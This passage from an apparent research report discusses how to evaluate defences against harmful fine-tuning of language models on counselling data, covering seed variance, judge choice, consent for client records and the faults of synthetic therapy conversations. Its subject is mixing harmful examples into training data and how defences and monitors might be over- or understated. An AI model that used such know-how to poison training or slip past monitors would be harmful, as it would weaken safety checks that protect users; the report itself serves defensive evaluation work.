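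CIFR's benign data don't include emotional support. Its harmful and benign runs are separate, so it doesn't test what happens when a few harmful examples are mixed into ordinary records. It also focuses on monitors that run while a model is in use, which need different tests from defences that change the training.

Researchers should publish the harmful score for every combination, along with its fine-tuning accuracy or reply quality and rate of false refusals. They should also name the worst combination, but only after rerunning it with new seeds. Suppose that 36 combinations have the same true harmful score and the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, about what Entesari and Fazlyab saw without a defence. The worst of the 36 would score about 8 points worse than the average by chance alone.

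Publishing the models' answers, where this is safe, would let others score them with a different judge. In Gringras's study, scoring by a keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Researchers should also state the main comparison and the smallest useful benefit in advance, because a design with hundreds of runs offers many ways to pick a flattering comparison. Gringras registered the main analysis before collecting the data, which is very rare in AI safety evaluation.

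### Privacy and consent

The most realistic test data would be a counselling service's own records, but people who seek counselling rarely expect anyone to train a model on what they say. Mandal and colleagues describe strict confidentiality rules as a major obstacle to collecting such data. They add that removing names and other details by hand is slow and that automatic methods are not robust enough. The earlier results on customer support messages suggest that anonymised records might also understate the damage.

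A service could run the evaluation on its own computers, using records from clients who had agreed to this specific use, and publish only the scores. It would have to delete the trained models, since a model can reproduce parts of its training data. Clients should also know that the researchers plan to mix harmful replies with their conversations. Outsiders couldn't repeat the evaluation, so the service should also test the same defences on ESConv.

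### Synthetic conversations and their faults

Synthetic conversations avoid most of these problems, but they differ from real ones in ways that could affect a defence. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten counselling datasets in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*. Only one of them, ESConv, consists entirely of conversations between real people. About 67% of ESConv conversations end with the help-seeker in a positive mood, compared with between 7% and 88% in the synthetic sets. ESConv's supporters also use a wider mix of strategies. No single strategy accounts for more than 24% of their turns, while questions and suggestions together make up 94% of supporters' turns in PsychEval, one of the synthetic sets.

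The most persistent difference is in how the two speakers affect each other. Gong and colleagues measured this as

I(X_t ; Y_{t+1} | Y_t)

where Y_t is the client's current level of distress, Y_{t+1} is the level at the client's next turn, and X_t is the emotion or strategy in the counsellor's turn between them. The quantity is zero if the counsellor's turn provides no information about the client's next state beyond what the current state provides. For the counsellor's emotion, adjusted for the stage of the conversation, it was 0.019 bits in ESConv and significantly lower in every synthetic set. Instructing GPT-4o to make the speakers more responsive raised it only from 0.001 to 0.002. Three newer models didn't come much closer. A language model labelled the emotions, and ESConv is a single dataset of peer support, so these results may not describe professional counselling.

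Other studies also found differences between synthetic and real therapy conversations. *CounselTraj* (2026) reports that synthetic clients tend to reveal a great deal at the start, while real ones open up gradually and often give very short answers. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) found that real speakers in cognitive behavioural therapy were more restrained than synthetic ones. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) examined a treatment for trauma and found that synthetic turns were on average about a sixth as long as real ones.

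These faults could bias a test in either direction:

- Shorter replies mean that a given number of harmful examples supplies more of the training text, which could overstate the damage.
- Replies written by a language model are probably easier for another model to predict. A defence that gives less weight to poorly predicted examples could then separate them from harmful ones more easily than it would with real replies.
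- A safety-trained model may write cautious replies that reinforce refusals, which would understate the damage from real conversations.

Some datasets are narrower than their size suggests. Mandal and colleagues based all their synthetic sessions on the records of only six patients. They also report that MentalChat16K, which Cheung and Yang used in their experiment with mental health data, contains single questions and answers rather than long conversations.

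PsyDial may be a good compromise. Its 2,382 Chinese conversations keep real counsellors' turns and replace only the clients' turns with generated text. Fine-tuning teaches a chatbot to produce the counsellor's turns, so it would learn from real replies. However, the generated clients still have some of the faults of fully synthetic ones, and the counsellors were replying to the clients' original words, not the generated text. Six clean-data runs on PsyDial, using two models with three seeds each, would also provide a first check on a language other than English.

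Fully synthetic data are most useful for changing one property at a time. Researchers could generate pairs of conversations that differ only in that one mentions self-harm, and see whether a defence treats them differently. Before relying on a synthetic set, they should test several defences on it and on ESConv. If the defences' benefits differ between the two, the synthetic set can't replace real conversations.

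### Comparing results with earlier papers

Testing a defence on new datasets makes it harder to compare with older defences, but the existing comparisons are already poor. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 defences and found that over 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence shared. Even when papers used the same datasets, the measured benefit of Booster ranged from large to negative.

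The proposed set keeps SST2 and GSM8K partly so that researchers can run them with BeaverTails and the usual settings to check that their version of a defence reproduces its published result. If it does, a poor result on ESConv is much better evidence that the defence doesn't carry over, because a mistake in the code is a less likely explanation.
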